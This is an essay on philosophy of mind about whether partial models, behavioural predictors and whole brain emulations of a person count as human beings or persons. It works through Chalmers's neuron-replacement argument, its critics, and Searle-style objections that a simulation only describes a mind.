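# When a Simulated Human Counts as a Human: Partial Models, Emulations and the Criteria for Personhood

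## What it means to ask whether a model of a human is a human

A model of a human is a description, nowadays usually a computer program, that stands in for some part of a human body, a human brain or a person's behaviour. Neuroscientists already run detailed models of small pieces of nervous system, such as the circuit that controls a lobster's stomach and the spinal network that makes a lamprey swim. The most ambitious form of this work is whole brain emulation, which Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, describe as scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. Nobody has done this to a human brain, but philosophers already argue about what such a model would be and whether anyone would owe it anything. The argument also applies to much cruder models, because every model leaves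 something out and it is not obvious which omissions matter.

Suppose a woman named Ines takes part in three projects. An engineer simulates the bones, tendons and muscles of her right hand, and the simulated fingers close when the right signal arrives. A company trains a program on her letters and interviews until it can usually predict how she would answer questions she has never been asked. Much later, a laboratory scans her whole brain and runs an emulation of it, with a simulated body it can move. Is any of these human? The hand seems clearly not to be, but the emulation is a much harder case. The program is also hard to classify, since someone who only exchanged messages with it might struggle to tell it from the emulation.

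### Three questions in one

The question "Is it human?" is hard partly because it can mean at least three things. The first is whether the model is a human being, a member of the biological species. The second is whether the model is a person, a being with the full moral status that people ordinarily grant to adult humans (a being has moral status if its interests count for its own sake). The third is whether the model is Ines, the same individual who walked into the laboratory.

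*On the Moral and Legal Status of Abortion* (Warren, 1973) shows how easily the biological question and the moral one are confused. Warren criticizes a familiar argument: it is wrong to kill innocent human beings; a fetus is an innocent human being; so it is wrong to kill a fetus. The first premise is self-evident only if "human being" means a full member of the moral community, and the second is uncontroversial only if it means a member of the species. If the meaning changes between premises, the conclusion does not follow, and if it stays the same, one of the premises assumes what it was supposed to prove. Warren goes on to argue that the moral community consists of persons rather than human beings. Many of her readers reject that view, but the term is ambiguous whether or not one accepts it.

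People can just as easily commit the same fallacy about software, in both directions. Someone might argue that an emulation of Ines has rights because it is a simulated human and humans have rights. Someone else might argue that the laboratory may delete the emulation because it is not human and only humans have rights. Both draw a conclusion about how to treat the emulation from a claim about what kind of thing it is, without justifying that step.

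The question of identity is also separate. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Personal Identity*, Eric Olson distinguishes what makes something a person at all from what makes a past or future being the same one as you, and he regards the questions in this area as largely independent. An embryo, for example, is a human being but not a person on John Locke's definition, which requires a thinking being that can reason, reflect and consider itself as the same thing at different times. A Martian who could do all that would be a person but not a human being. Ines's identical twin is both a human being and a person, but is not Ines. Olson also raises the possibility that someone might survive into an irreversible vegetative state, and so remain the same individual without still being a person in Locke's sense.

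Locke's definition concerns mental capacities, though, and moving from those capacities to moral status requires a further argument. People who hold that every human being is a person will dispute what the embryo example shows. Both sides agree that the embryo is biologically human, but they disagree about what makes something a person.

Sandberg and Bostrom faced the same split when they asked what would count as success in emulating a brain. Their list of criteria does not include membership of *Homo sapiens*. An emulation might show the full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species, or go further and produce activity more like that of Ines's brain than of any other. Beyond this, it might be able to fill her social role, have the kind of experiences her brain would have had, or be a continuation of Ines herself. They include these last three criteria for their philosophical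 interest but set them aside as poorly understood and hard to test, and they add that it is not obvious how the criteria relate to one another.

### Simulation, emulation and behavioural model

Sandberg and Bostrom define a simulation as mimicking a system's outward results, and an emulation as mimicking the internal causes of those results. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, keep the distinction but adjust the definitions. They define a simulation as any computation that tracks how some measurable quantity of a system changes over time, and an emulation as a simulation that does so by reproducing the system's internal mechanisms. Their wording is more convenient because it lets "simulation" serve as the general term.

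A footnote in the 2008 roadmap makes the idea exact. Let a system S have a state x(t), a rule f that updates the state given some input I, and a readout g that turns the state into output:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

Let T be another system with state X, rule F and readout G. T simulates S if, given nearly the same starting state and the same inputs, it stays within a set tolerance of S and gives matching outputs. T emulates S if, in addition, F is the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. This extra condition stops a modeller from getting the right outputs just by choosing a clever G.

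Brains probably fail this strict test. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, and a chaotic system magnifies tiny differences in its starting state until the copy and the original diverge. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already present in the brain, so that whatever the emulation does is something the original might have done. An emulation of Ines need not choose the same breakfast as Ines every day, because Ines herself might choose differently if someone could rerun her week.

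A behavioural model predicts what a person would say or do from statistical patterns in past behaviour, without reproducing how the brain produces it. Linssen and Koene compare two ways of forecasting the weather, one using a statistical summary of temperature and rainfall on previous days and the other simulating the currents of the atmosphere. Both may give the same forecast for tomorrow. They should differ when conditions arise that the records do not cover, because the simulation can still model how the air moves, while the summary has no relevant data. The program trained on Ines's letters is like the statistical summary, and the emulation is like the simulation. The emulation may still predict her less accurately on a given day, just as a crude simulation of the atmosphere can give a worse forecast than a good statistical summary.

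It can be hard to tell from the outside which sort of model one is looking at, as a recent dispute shows. In March 2026 a company called Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fruit fly that walked, groomed itself and fed, and its chief executive appeared to confirm that the company had uploaded a fly. The Carboncopies Foundation, the emulation research group to which Linssen and Koene belong, replied with *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026). According to Carboncopies, the walking and grooming were routines already written into the simulated body, and the model of the fly's brain did little more than switch them on. Such a body may still look like a fly when it receives random signals, so the video alone could not settle the dispute. Carboncopies compares the demonstration to a display that has no clockwork and shows the right time only because someone is feeding it a list of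 times. Carboncopies is not a neutral judge, since it has its own testing project to promote, and neither its post nor Eon's announcement was peer-reviewed.

### What a model can leave out

Every model is an abstraction that keeps some features of its object and drops the rest. Linssen and Koene grant that a model of a brain will never contain every detail of the brain, just as no model of the atmosphere contains every detail of the air. Incompleteness alone therefore cannot disqualify a model from being human, and it matters which features are missing.

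A model of a human may leave out parts of the human. A simulation of a hand can lack the arm, heart and brain, and an emulation of one brain region lacks all the other regions. Such a partial model can still be arbitrarily accurate about the part it covers.

A model can include every part and still lack detail. Neuroscientists often model a single neuron as thousands of small electrical compartments, then merge compartments to save computing time. The simplified model still responds to inputs much as the detailed one did, but its errors grow gradually as the number of compartments falls. Linssen and Koene report no established rule for how many are enough.

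A model may also lack the mechanism, as the program that predicts Ines's answers does. Nothing in that program corresponds to a neuron, a memory trace or a brain region; it connects questions to likely replies in some other way. Linssen and Koene point out that it makes sense to speak of a model's level of detail only if the model has a mechanism. So more data will not gradually turn the company's program into a coarse emulation. Another thousand interviews would improve its record of what Ines says but provide no direct information about how she comes to say it.

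Sandberg and Bostrom set out eleven levels of detail for models that have a mechanism, adapting a scheme that John Fiala introduced at a workshop in Oxford in 2007. From level 4 to level 10, each level includes everything in the one before it and adds something.

| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information and its processing, in high-level terms, as in classic AI |
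| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Brain areas as functional modules, joined by a wiring plan common to the species |
| 3 | Analog network population | Groups of neurons and their connections, with activity averaged over time |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Adds the firing of neurons and the changing states of synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Adds ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages |
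| 6 | Metabolome | Adds concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters |
| 7 | Proteome | Adds concentrations of proteins and levels of gene expression |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | Adds the way proteins assemble into larger units |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Adds where those units sit, and the cell's internal geometry |
| 10 | Single molecules | Adds the positions of individual molecules |
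| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

A modeller at level 1 of the table needs little computing power but must understand what each part of the brain is for, which nobody yet does. A modeller near level 11 can rely on well-understood physics but needs enormous, perhaps impossibly large, amounts of data and computation.

In an informal poll, the workshop's participants mostly thought whole brain emulation would require levels 4 to 6. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought early emulations might need level 8 or 9. These were guesses by a small group of interested experts about reproducing a brain's activity, not about the level at which a model would become a person. The levels do matter for identity, however. A level 2 model uses a wiring plan common to the whole species, so it could represent a human brain in general but hardly Ines's in particular.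 Fiala thought capturing an individual would take at least level 4, and others at the workshop said level 5.

### Kinds by function and kinds by descent

Whether a model of a human can be a human depends partly on what sort of kind the word "human" names. In 1982 surgeons first successfully implanted an artificial heart, the Jarvik-7. It is natural to call the device a heart because it does a heart's job, and many philosophers think that doing this job is what makes something a heart. On this view hearts are a functional kind, which means that what they are made of matters only so far as it affects what they can do. If "human" named a functional kind, a good enough emulation could be human even though it runs on a chip.

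In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species* entry, Marc Ereshefsky explains that on the prevailing evolutionary view, an organism belongs to a species because of its place in a line of descent, whatever its traits. He compares this to a family, where his son's best friend may look just like his son without being a member. On this view, being part of the human lineage is necessary and sufficient for being human, so a baby born without the capacity for reason is human and a reasoning creature from outside the lineage is not. Opponents include Michael Devitt, who argues that each species has an inner essence, a cluster of mostly intrinsic properties that causes its members' typical traits. An emulation would probably not be human on his view either, because it has no cells or genes to contain such an essence.

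The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp and, by coincidence, turning it into a perfect physical replica of him, called Swampman. Ruth Garrett Millikan, a philosopher of biology and language, argues in *On Swampkinds* (1996) that Swampman would not belong to *Homo sapiens* because he is not descended from humans, just as an animal exactly like a dog would not be a dog unless it was born of dogs. By this argument, a software replica of a human would not belong to *Homo sapiens* either, however closely it matched the original.

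In *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"* (1999), Millikan asks why studying one member of a group ever tells us about the rest. With a historical kind, it does so because the members were copied from one another or from the same models, or took shape in the same continuing environment. For example, examining a few 1969 Plymouth Valiants shows where the others will rust, because they were all built from one plan with similar machines. A shared function doesn't support this kind of inference. Jade is two minerals that resemble each other for unrelated reasons, so a discovery about one is no evidence about the other. Millikan likewise concludes that human, Martian and robot psychology would have to be separate sciences, even if all three creatures had beliefs and desires in the functional sense.

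Millikan's claim about robots covers only those whose design nobody copied from humans. An emulation built from a scan of Ines is copied from a human, and in far more detail than any car is copied from its plan. So although the emulation is outside the species, it could still share a historical kind with Ines, which an accidental duplicate does not, and findings about human psychology might carry over to it because of that shared history. This extends Millikan's argument to a case she was not writing about, but it suggests that something can fall outside *Homo sapiens* and still have something to do with human nature.

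Function and history are also harder to separate than the artificial heart suggests. Mohan Matthen observes in *Millikan's Historical Kinds* that her account defines organs partly by how they came to have their role. Millikan says that an organ which focuses light for no purpose is not an eye. An artificial heart presumably passes, because its makers meant it to pump blood. Swampman fails because nothing in his head is there for the purpose of thinking, and Millikan accepts that he therefore does not think. Many philosophers find this very hard to believe of a creature that would talk and act exactly as Davidson did, and treat the case as an objection to her theory.

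Descent also leaves some cases hard to classify. The article *Will We Really Know Them When We See Them?* points out that a woman with a prosthetic arm is still human and a pig with human organs is still a pig, but that a human body controlled by an entirely artificial brain is much harder to classify. None of Ines's three models is a mixture of that kind. If descent decides who is a human being, then neither the hand, the answering program nor the emulation is one, regardless of how it works. Descent therefore cannot explain why the emulation seems so much harder to dismiss than the hand. The remaining disagreement is over whether "person" works more like "heart", so that doing the right things in the right way is enough to be one.

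## The view that the right causal organisation makes a person

If "person" works like "heart", then Ines is a person because of what goes on inside her, and anything in which the same things go on in the same way is a person too. Functionalists hold a similar view about minds, on which a pain or a belief is whatever state has the right causes and the right effects on behaviour and other mental states. Computational functionalists add that these causes and effects are steps in a computation, so running the right computation is enough for a mind, whatever hardware runs it. Their slogan is that the mind is the software of the brain. *Computational functionalism probably can't explain phenomenal consciousness*, which criticises the view, describes it as the claim that mental activity is the execution of a program.

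The slogan is too loose to apply to an emulation, because it doesn't settle what counts as the same program. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) defends a stricter claim about conscious experience, the principle of organisational invariance. According to this principle, if a system has conscious experiences, any system with the same functional organisation, at a fine enough grain, has qualitatively identical experiences. (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks.) On this view, if an emulation of Ines has the organisation of her brain, it has experiences that feel exactly like hers.

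### What has to stay the same

A functional organisation, in Chalmers's sense, consists of a number of components, a set of possible states for each, and rules for how the states depend on one another and on input, and how output depends on them. With n components, and with the notation used earlier for emulation, the rules are:

xᵢ(t+1) = fᵢ(x₁(t), …, xₙ(t), I(t)) for each component i,  O(t) = g(x₁(t), …, xₙ(t))

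A physical system has this organisation if it divides into n physical parts whose states actually depend on one another in this pattern. The parts can be made of anything. Sandberg and Bostrom's strict definition of emulation is similar but less demanding. It requires only a one-to-one relabelling of the states of the whole system, whereas this definition requires a counterpart for every component. If the description goes neuron by neuron, each neuron needs a counterpart in the emulation that does what the neuron did.

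A brain's organisation depends on how finely one divides it. Ines's brain is a simple two-part system if it is divided only into two interacting hemispheres, and many mindless things share that structure. Chalmers therefore requires a division fine enough to determine everything the system is able and disposed to do. He thinks a division into neurons is probably fine enough, and that a coarser one might be. He also requires the two systems being compared to be in corresponding states at the time, because a sleeping twin could share Ines's organisation without sharing her experiences. Systems that meet both requirements are functional isomorphs.

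Chalmers means the principle as a law of nature. He grants that an isomorph of Ines that experiences nothing can be described without contradiction, but he denies that one could exist in the actual world. Someone who thinks experience is something more than the physical brain can therefore still accept the principle, provided that experience follows organisation in a lawful way. Without some assumption of this kind, perfect imitation does little to show that an emulation is conscious. Kent (2019) points out in *Replication Ethics* that, unless functionalism about consciousness is true, an emulation could capture everything that produces a person's behaviour and still not be conscious.

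The principle also leaves open whether a computer can have a brain's organisation. If neurons do something that no program can reproduce, then no ordinary program is an isomorph of Ines, and the principle doesn't apply to emulations. People sometimes argue that a program can reproduce whatever neurons do by citing the Church-Turing thesis, which is roughly the claim that a simple abstract computer called a Turing machine can carry out any calculation that a person could do by following rules. Pigliucci (2013), quoting Jack Copeland, objects that this doesn't follow, because the brain might obey exact laws and still not be something a Turing machine can simulate. Chalmers sees little evidence that neurons are uncomputable, but anyone who expects an emulation to be conscious still needs the separate premise that what neurons do is computable.

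### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Arguments over functionalism used to end in a clash of intuitions. The philosopher Ned Block imagined the population of China passing signals to reproduce the organisation of a brain, and found it bizarre to suppose that the country would then have a mind. John Searle thought the same about a suitable arrangement of water pipes. Chalmers replies that it is just as hard to see why 100 billion neurons should produce experience, yet they do, so strangeness doesn't rule out water pipes either. He built the replacement argument to get past this clash of intuitions.

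Suppose, for the sake of contradiction, that a silicon isomorph of Ines would experience nothing. Surgeons start to turn Ines into that isomorph by replacing one neuron with a chip that does its local job. Converters pick up the electrical and chemical signals from neighbouring cells, the chip computes a response, and other converters release the right signals in return. Next, the surgeons replace a neighbouring neuron. The two chips can exchange signals digitally, without any chemistry between them. The silicon patches grow and merge until no neurons remain. If other brain cells turn out to matter, the surgeons replace those as well.

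Ines has the same functional organisation at every stage, so she behaves the same way. Chalmers sets the scene at a basketball game, where at the start she sees bright red and yellow uniforms, hears a loud crowd and feels her head throb. By assumption, she experiences nothing at the end. Her experience must therefore either vanish all at once at some step or fade over many. If neither is believable, the assumption is wrong and her experience stays the same throughout.

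Chalmers finds it hard to believe that experience could vanish all at once, because replacing a single neuron would then have to eliminate a whole field of vivid experience, and putting the neuron back would restore it. Any cut-off point would be arbitrary. If the molecules in that neuron were replaced a few at a time, the loss would depend on a handful of them. Chalmers argues that no known fundamental law has a break of this kind.

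Miguel Ángel Sebastián and Manolo Martínez have tried to make sudden loss respectable with a model from dynamics, which Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, describes and criticises. In the model, the vividness of experience H changes over time according to

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

where L corresponds to the number of active neurons. As L falls, vividness at first settles at a positive value. Past a threshold, zero is the only value at which it can settle, so one more lost neuron sends it there. Mogensen answers that nobody has given a reason to think vividness obeys such an equation. Besides, H still changes continuously on its way to zero, and the equation alone doesn't settle whether the fall would be quick or slow.

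Fading looks more natural, but halfway through, Ines might see tepid pink where she used to see bright red, hear the crowd as a distant rumble and feel only a twinge in her head. She would still rave about the bright uniforms and complain about the noise and the headache, because her functional organisation has not changed. If judging something is a matter of functional organisation, she also sincerely judges that the colours are bright. She would then be conscious, attentive and reasonable, but wrong about nearly everything she is experiencing. Chalmers thinks this is very implausible. Experience does fade when someone falls asleep, for instance, but so does their mental functioning.

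Searle described a different outcome. As chips replace her neurons, Ines notices with horror that she is going blind, but she hears her own voice calmly reporting a red object. In this version, she would not be mistaken about her own experience. Chalmers replies that nothing in the system could underlie her horror. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did when she was enjoying the game, and the chips are doing what the missing neurons would have done. A change from "nice game" to panic ought to show up somewhere in the processing, even if it never affects what she says.

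The argument so far has produced a brain made of chips, but an emulation is a program, so Chalmers extends the argument by further small changes. He imagines replacing each neuron with a tiny clerk who follows the neuron's rule. Clerks then take over one another's jobs, keeping written records of each component's state, until a single clerk does every job and the organisation exists only among the records. Chalmers concludes that if the records still affect one another in the original pattern, the system has the original experiences, though the clerk does not. An emulation running on a single processor is much like this, with memory in place of paper. Critics who regard a simulation as a mere description of a brain reject this step in particular.

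Chalmers has a companion argument about whether an isomorph might have different experiences, such as blue where Ines has red. If it did, then somewhere along the series from Ines to the isomorph there would be two systems that differ in at most a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences. If the differing silicon circuit were installed in Ines's head as a backup, flipping a switch back and forth would make her experience jump between red and something else, while she paid full attention and noticed nothing. Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima argue in *Let's Dance!* that this argument equivocates, and Mogensen reports that Chalmers has come to think the fading argument is stronger.

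The switch cannot test every difference. A circuit that runs much faster than its surroundings won't fit into them, so an emulation running at a hundred times normal speed would need slowing down before the comparison. The switch also cannot change a system's past. Chalmers finds the idea that experience depends directly on history unattractive, because the distant past would have to affect present experience without leaving any present physical trace. His principle implies that Swampman, the accidental duplicate of Davidson, has Davidson's experiences from the moment he appears, whatever Millikan's theory implies about Swampman's thoughts.

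### Could she be so wrong about her own experience?

The replacement argument depends heavily on the claim that a rational, attentive subject could not be so mistaken about her own experience. People do sometimes make roughly this kind of mistake; patients with Anton syndrome, for example, are blind but insist that they can see. Chalmers answers that such patients are not fully rational. Their belief-forming mechanisms are damaged, and they make up explanations to cover the gaps, whereas the half-replaced Ines talks sensibly.

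According to Mogensen, Block doubts that Ines is so healthy. Her capacity to introspect and report what she finds is failing completely, which would naturally count as a malfunction. Chalmers says that her processes work as well as they ever did because they have the same organisation. But part of the disagreement is whether having the same organisation guarantees that everything is working, so Block's complaint is fair. Mogensen agrees, though he also thinks something bizarre is going on in the half-replaced subject and wouldn't be surprised if someone repaired Chalmers's argument.

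It is also unclear why anyone should trust Ines's reports when she is half replaced. Someone who denies that the fully silicon Ines is conscious already thinks her sincere reports of bright colours are false, and the half-replaced Ines makes the same reports for the same structural reason. Chalmers says there would be no point in performing the switch experiment, since the subject would certainly report no change, and adds that this would leave him even more convinced. But his opponents predict the same report, so it cannot count as evidence against them.

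That leaves the general rule that rational subjects are usually right about their experiences, which Chalmers offers as an empirical regularity. The rule works well for people whose brains consist of neurons, but nobody has observed a case in which the material of a brain changed and its organisation did not. Some theories of ordinary brains also cast doubt on the rule. According to the neuroscientist Victor Lamme, activity confined to the back of the brain can be enough for visual experience, whether or not the information becomes available for report. If he is right, a healthy person can have a visual experience without judging that they are having it.

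Mogensen also has a subtler reply, on which he can accept the rule and still resist the conclusion. Suppose that Ines's experience of the game is a particular large-scale pattern of brain activity. During the replacement the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity. Mogensen compares this to replacing a bronze statue of Aristotle with gold, bit by bit. At some point there is no fact of the matter about whether there is still a bronze statue of Aristotle, but there is never a bronze statue of anyone else. Likewise, halfway through the operation it is indeterminate whether Ines has her original vivid experience, but she definitely doesn't have a dim one instead. So nobody in the series is both definitely conscious and wrong about what she is experiencing.

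This answer commits Mogensen to borderline cases of consciousness, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, find very hard to believe in. He replies that consciousness presumably evolved by small steps, and that anyone who identifies it with brain activity should expect its boundary to be as vague as the boundary of a brain. For readers who think every vague word has a hidden sharp boundary, he adds another comparison. If someone writes out a sentence about bright yellow socks again and again, pressing more lightly each time, the writing gets fainter but the socks it describes stay just as bright. When the writing is finally too faint to be a sentence, the description ends all at once. Vivid experience might also end suddenly, even though the brain activity that carries it fades gradually.

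Mogensen also has to deal with the case where surgeons begin with all the neurons that encode what Ines sees. He holds that parts of a brain pattern are conscious only as parts of the whole, so the neurons for hearing would not stay conscious on their own. This avoids the conclusion that she would hear the crowd, see nothing and insist that she could see, which would be the same massive error as before. He points out that Chalmers accepts a similar holism about experience. People who reject holism because they find Lamme's theory convincing already have a reason to doubt the rule about rational subjects.

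The replacement argument therefore doesn't refute the view that consciousness requires neural tissue. Defenders of that view can follow Block in rejecting the rule, or Mogensen in accepting vagueness and holism. But these replies show only that the view can survive the argument, and they give no reason to think that neurons matter for anything beyond what they do. Someone with no prior commitment still has some reason to side with Chalmers, because it is simpler to suppose that Ines's experience stays the same than to accept any of these complications.

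### Is there a level that a program could copy?

The argument so far assumes that chips or programs can do what neurons do. This kind of substitution is easy in a computer because engineers build computers in layers. According to The New Atlantis, each layer needs one beneath it but would work equally well on a different one, and whole brain emulation relies on the mind being layered in the same way. If it isn't, an emulation may have to copy the whole physical brain.

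EuanMcLean (2024), in *Is the mind a program?*, turns this worry into three conditions. He questions a practical version of computational functionalism, which holds that a coarse simulation of a brain, running at normal speed on a computer that could fit on Earth, would have the same conscious experience as the brain. His companion post, *Two flavors of computational functionalism*, separates this from a theoretical version that allows simulation in unlimited physical detail. For the practical version to be true, some abstraction of the brain must be simple enough to run on such a computer. It must also be causally closed, meaning that its later states can be predicted from its present state and any inputs, without the details it omits. Finally, it must contain everything that determines the brain's experience.

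Closure can be put exactly. Let a be the abstraction, which takes a full physical state s of the brain and keeps only some of the information in it. A program P simulates the change from state s₁ to state s₂, as seen through a, if

P(a(s₁)) = a(s₂)

for all such pairs of states. Suppose two brain states look the same through a but lead to futures that look different through a. Then P receives the same input in both cases and must get at least one of them wrong. The modeller can repair this by adding the missing detail to a, but each addition makes the abstraction less simple.

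The obvious candidate is the pattern of firing among neurons, which EuanMcLean estimates would take about 10¹⁵ parameters to capture. He doubts that this pattern is closed, because there was no evolutionary pressure to separate software from hardware. A brain never has to run another brain's program, and separation wastes energy. He notes that computer chips modelled on neural circuits, which separate the two less, can be up to 10,000 times more efficient than ordinary processors. Natural selection also tends to reuse existing structures, which doesn't favour cleanly separated modules.

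His main biological example is ATP, the molecule that cells use to carry energy. ATP also spreads waves of calcium through the brain's support cells, and these waves affect how neurons fire. ATP breaks down into adenosine, which inhibits firing and makes people sleepy. Inside neurons, ATP is also used to make another signalling molecule, which alters their responses in less than a second. A model of firing alone leaves all this out. A modeller who adds ATP must then add what its movements depend on, including temperature and electric fields among other things, and these additions require still more.

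In the comments under the post, Charlie Steiner pointed out that a laptop isn't perfectly closed either, since a loose wire can change what it does, yet nobody concludes that it runs no software. Steven Byrnes imagined someone secretly setting a basement thermostat to 20.1 degrees instead of 20. The difference would eventually change what he thought, but the thoughts would still be his, and so would the kind of consciousness. These replies fit Sandberg and Bostrom's allowance for noise, under which P only has to produce a later state that the brain might well have reached.

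EuanMcLean accepts that closure comes in degrees, but so many mechanisms might matter that he thinks at least one probably does. Seth Herd, who describes a 23-year career in computational neuroscience, disagrees. He argues that if consciousness depended on all these interactions, people would lose it whenever they came near a magnet or their salt balance slipped. JBlack points out that failing to replicate one brain perfectly is very different from failing to produce any conscious emulation at all. EuanMcLean replies that his post was only about reproducing the same experience, and leaves the broader question for later.

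Herd's point is strong against the idea that every molecule matters, but it doesn't show that neural firing is enough. A good emulation would have to include the effect of adenosine, for example. That need not ruin the project, because adding such chemicals moves the model to about level 6 in Sandberg and Bostrom's table, which is within the range that most of their workshop expected. The objection becomes serious only if each addition requires another at a finer level of detail, and only tests on actual brain models can show whether that happens.

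The philosopher Rosa Cao develops a related objection at greater length in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* (2022). She argues that a part's function limits what it could be made of, and that neurons do far more than fire. They regulate themselves, change their own future responses and react to many chemicals, in ways that are closely tied to keeping the cell alive. If all of that counts as part of a neuron's function, perhaps only something very like a neuron could perform it. She notes that simulating less than a millisecond of a single interaction between two proteins takes enormous computing power. Mogensen also links Peter Godfrey-Smith's *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* (2016) to the possibility that the laws of nature allow nothing without neurons or similar cells to have the same functional organisation as a brain.

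Neither of them needs to deny Chalmers's principle, and Cao says her argument is compatible with it. The principle is a conditional claim that if something has the organisation, it has the experience. Chalmers says that if silicon cannot do a neuron's job, silicon systems are irrelevant to the principle. That defends the principle well but doesn't help anyone who hopes to emulate Ines. Cao still regards herself as a functionalist. She thinks that function makes a mind and that, as it happens, only biology can provide the function.

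A functionalist who wants emulations to count as persons can answer that Cao includes too much detail in the causal organisation. Chalmers requires only enough detail to determine what the whole system is disposed to do. Brains keep working while their molecules constantly change, which suggests that much of the molecular detail is not essential to those dispositions. The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta, whom Cao discusses, compares the stable patterns in a brain to the spiral of a tornado, which persists while the air in it moves. Cao doubts that such patterns can be found for a whole mind, but she is more optimistic about narrow abilities, some of which computer models already reproduce fairly well.

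Her point also applies differently to a chip and to a complete emulation. A chip among living cells has to exchange real chemicals with them and fit into the same space. A complete emulation simulates the neighbouring cells too, so it doesn't have to feed or repair living neurons. It still has to compute everything that matters, and nobody knows how much computation that would take.

A separate objection to computationalism concerns what an emulation's thoughts are about. Suppose Ines is adjusting her blankets in bed to keep comfortable when someone secretly scans her and her room and starts a perfect simulation of both. The copy goes on adjusting simulated blankets. The copy's survival depends on the temperature of the computer, which will fail if it overheats, but her thoughts about temperature are about the simulated room. Partly because her mind can run on any hardware, her thoughts don't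 track the condition of the hardware she actually runs on.

The simplest reply to the objection is that we could tell the copy about her situation and give her access to a thermometer on the machine. Some defenders of the objection say that she would then no longer be a perfect simulation of Ines, who hasn't been told this. But only the input differs. Ines would also begin to think differently if a doctor told her something alarming about her brain, and nobody would say that this changed what kind of system she was. Functionalists can add that simulated cold plays the same part in the copy's life as cold plays in Ines's, such as making her reach for a blanket.

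The objection does show that an emulation could struggle to look after itself, at least until it learned what it was running on. Its defenders mostly claim that this would be difficult, rather than impossible, to fix. A person deceived about where she is can still feel cold, and an emulation might too, because the objection concerns only what the emulation's thoughts refer to and how well it can look after itself.

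### What this implies for Ines's three models

The program trained on Ines's letters has none of her brain's organisation, so Chalmers's principle gives no reason to think it has her experiences. The principle also gives no reason to think the program has no experiences, because it states only a sufficient condition for having a certain experience. The replacement argument cannot be extended to such a program by gradually replacing ever larger pieces of the brain with single devices that have the same outward behaviour. That argument relied on the brain's internal organisation staying fixed, which was the reason for thinking that Ines's judgements stayed fixed too. Once the devices replace that organisation, her judgements might change or disappear while her answers remain the same.

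An accurate simulation of her hand has the organisation of a hand, and no one thinks a hand has experiences by itself. It is less clear whether an emulation of her visual cortex would have them. If Lamme is right that local activity can be enough for seeing, a functionalist might have to accept that the emulated cortex sees something, even with no one there to report it. But if a part of a brain has experiences only as part of a larger whole, the emulated cortex sees nothing until someone connects it to the rest.

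The principle applies most clearly to the full emulation. If the emulation preserves the organisation of Ines's brain in fine enough detail, it feels what she would feel. For a functionalist, memory, belief and character also depend on organisation, so it would have those too. If full moral status depends on having such a mind, the emulation is a person even though it is not a member of *Homo sapiens*. The principle does not cover an emulation that is too coarse. Such an emulation might still have a mind of its own, somewhat unlike hers, but the replacement argument would give no reason to think so.

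## The view that a simulation only describes a person

Suppose a laboratory emulates Ines's brain neuron by neuron, in enough detail to satisfy any functionalist. Some philosophers and scientists would say the laboratory has still produced only a very good description of her. In their view, a program that computes what a brain will do is not a mind, just as a weather forecast is not weather. They argue mostly about experience rather than personhood, but their conclusion also applies to personhood if a person must be able to have experiences.

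### Simulating a process and producing it

The philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) is the classic statement of this view. Searle saw no reason to expect a simulated mind to understand anything, since a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet and a simulated fire burns nothing down. In his main example, the Chinese room, a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook that tells him which Chinese characters to send out in response to the ones that come in. The rules work so well that people outside take his answers for a native speaker's. He does everything a computer running the same program would do, but he doesn't understand any of the Chinese. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols according to rules isn't enough for understanding.

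The usual reply is that the man is only part of the room, and the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and still not understand Chinese. This assumes that any understanding in the man's head must be his own. Chalmers's clerk, who runs a whole brain from written records, doesn't have the experiences that Chalmers attributes to the records. A functionalist can likewise say that the system of memorised rules understands Chinese even though the man doesn't.

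Searle held that a brain produces a mind through its causal powers, much as a stomach digests food. He thought some other material might have equivalent powers, but that it couldn't get them by running a program. According to *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Ma and Kanai, 2026), he later argued that symbols aren't part of physics, since the same physical states can be read as different symbols.

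### A simulator that produces no gravity

*We are not living in a simulation* (dfranke, 2011), a post on the forum LessWrong, argued more explicitly from the contrast between simulating and producing. It disputed a premise of Nick Bostrom's argument that people might be living in a computer simulation. Bostrom assumed that a computer would have experiences if it reproduced the processes of a human brain in enough detail, perhaps synapse by synapse.

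The post defines a simulator as a physical device that helps an observer work out the states and behaviour of some system. A simulator is perfect if it can correctly answer any question about any part of the simulated space and time, according to a formal model of physics. A perfect simulator is easy to build for a very simple universe. If the universe contains only two spheres that orbit each other under Newton's law of gravity, an ordinary computer can calculate where they will be at any time. Even if the spheres are as big as Jupiter and the computer calculates their gravity perfectly, the computer exerts no more gravity than it did when it was switched off.

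The post argues that reasoning about a physical phenomenon doesn't produce it, and that experiences are physical phenomena. A computer could therefore reason perfectly about a brain, and even report correctly what the person was feeling, without feeling anything itself.

dfranke draws a strong conclusion about what an artificial mind would need. A machine that grips as a human does must have the form of a human hand, and a machine that experiences as a human does must have the form of a human brain. The simulation of Ines's hand fits this well, because it can close its fingers around a simulated cup while the real cup stays on the table. But a prosthetic hand can pick up the real cup without any muscle or bone. It has to resemble Ines's hand only in the ways that matter for gripping, so the analogy doesn't tell us which features of a brain matter for experience.

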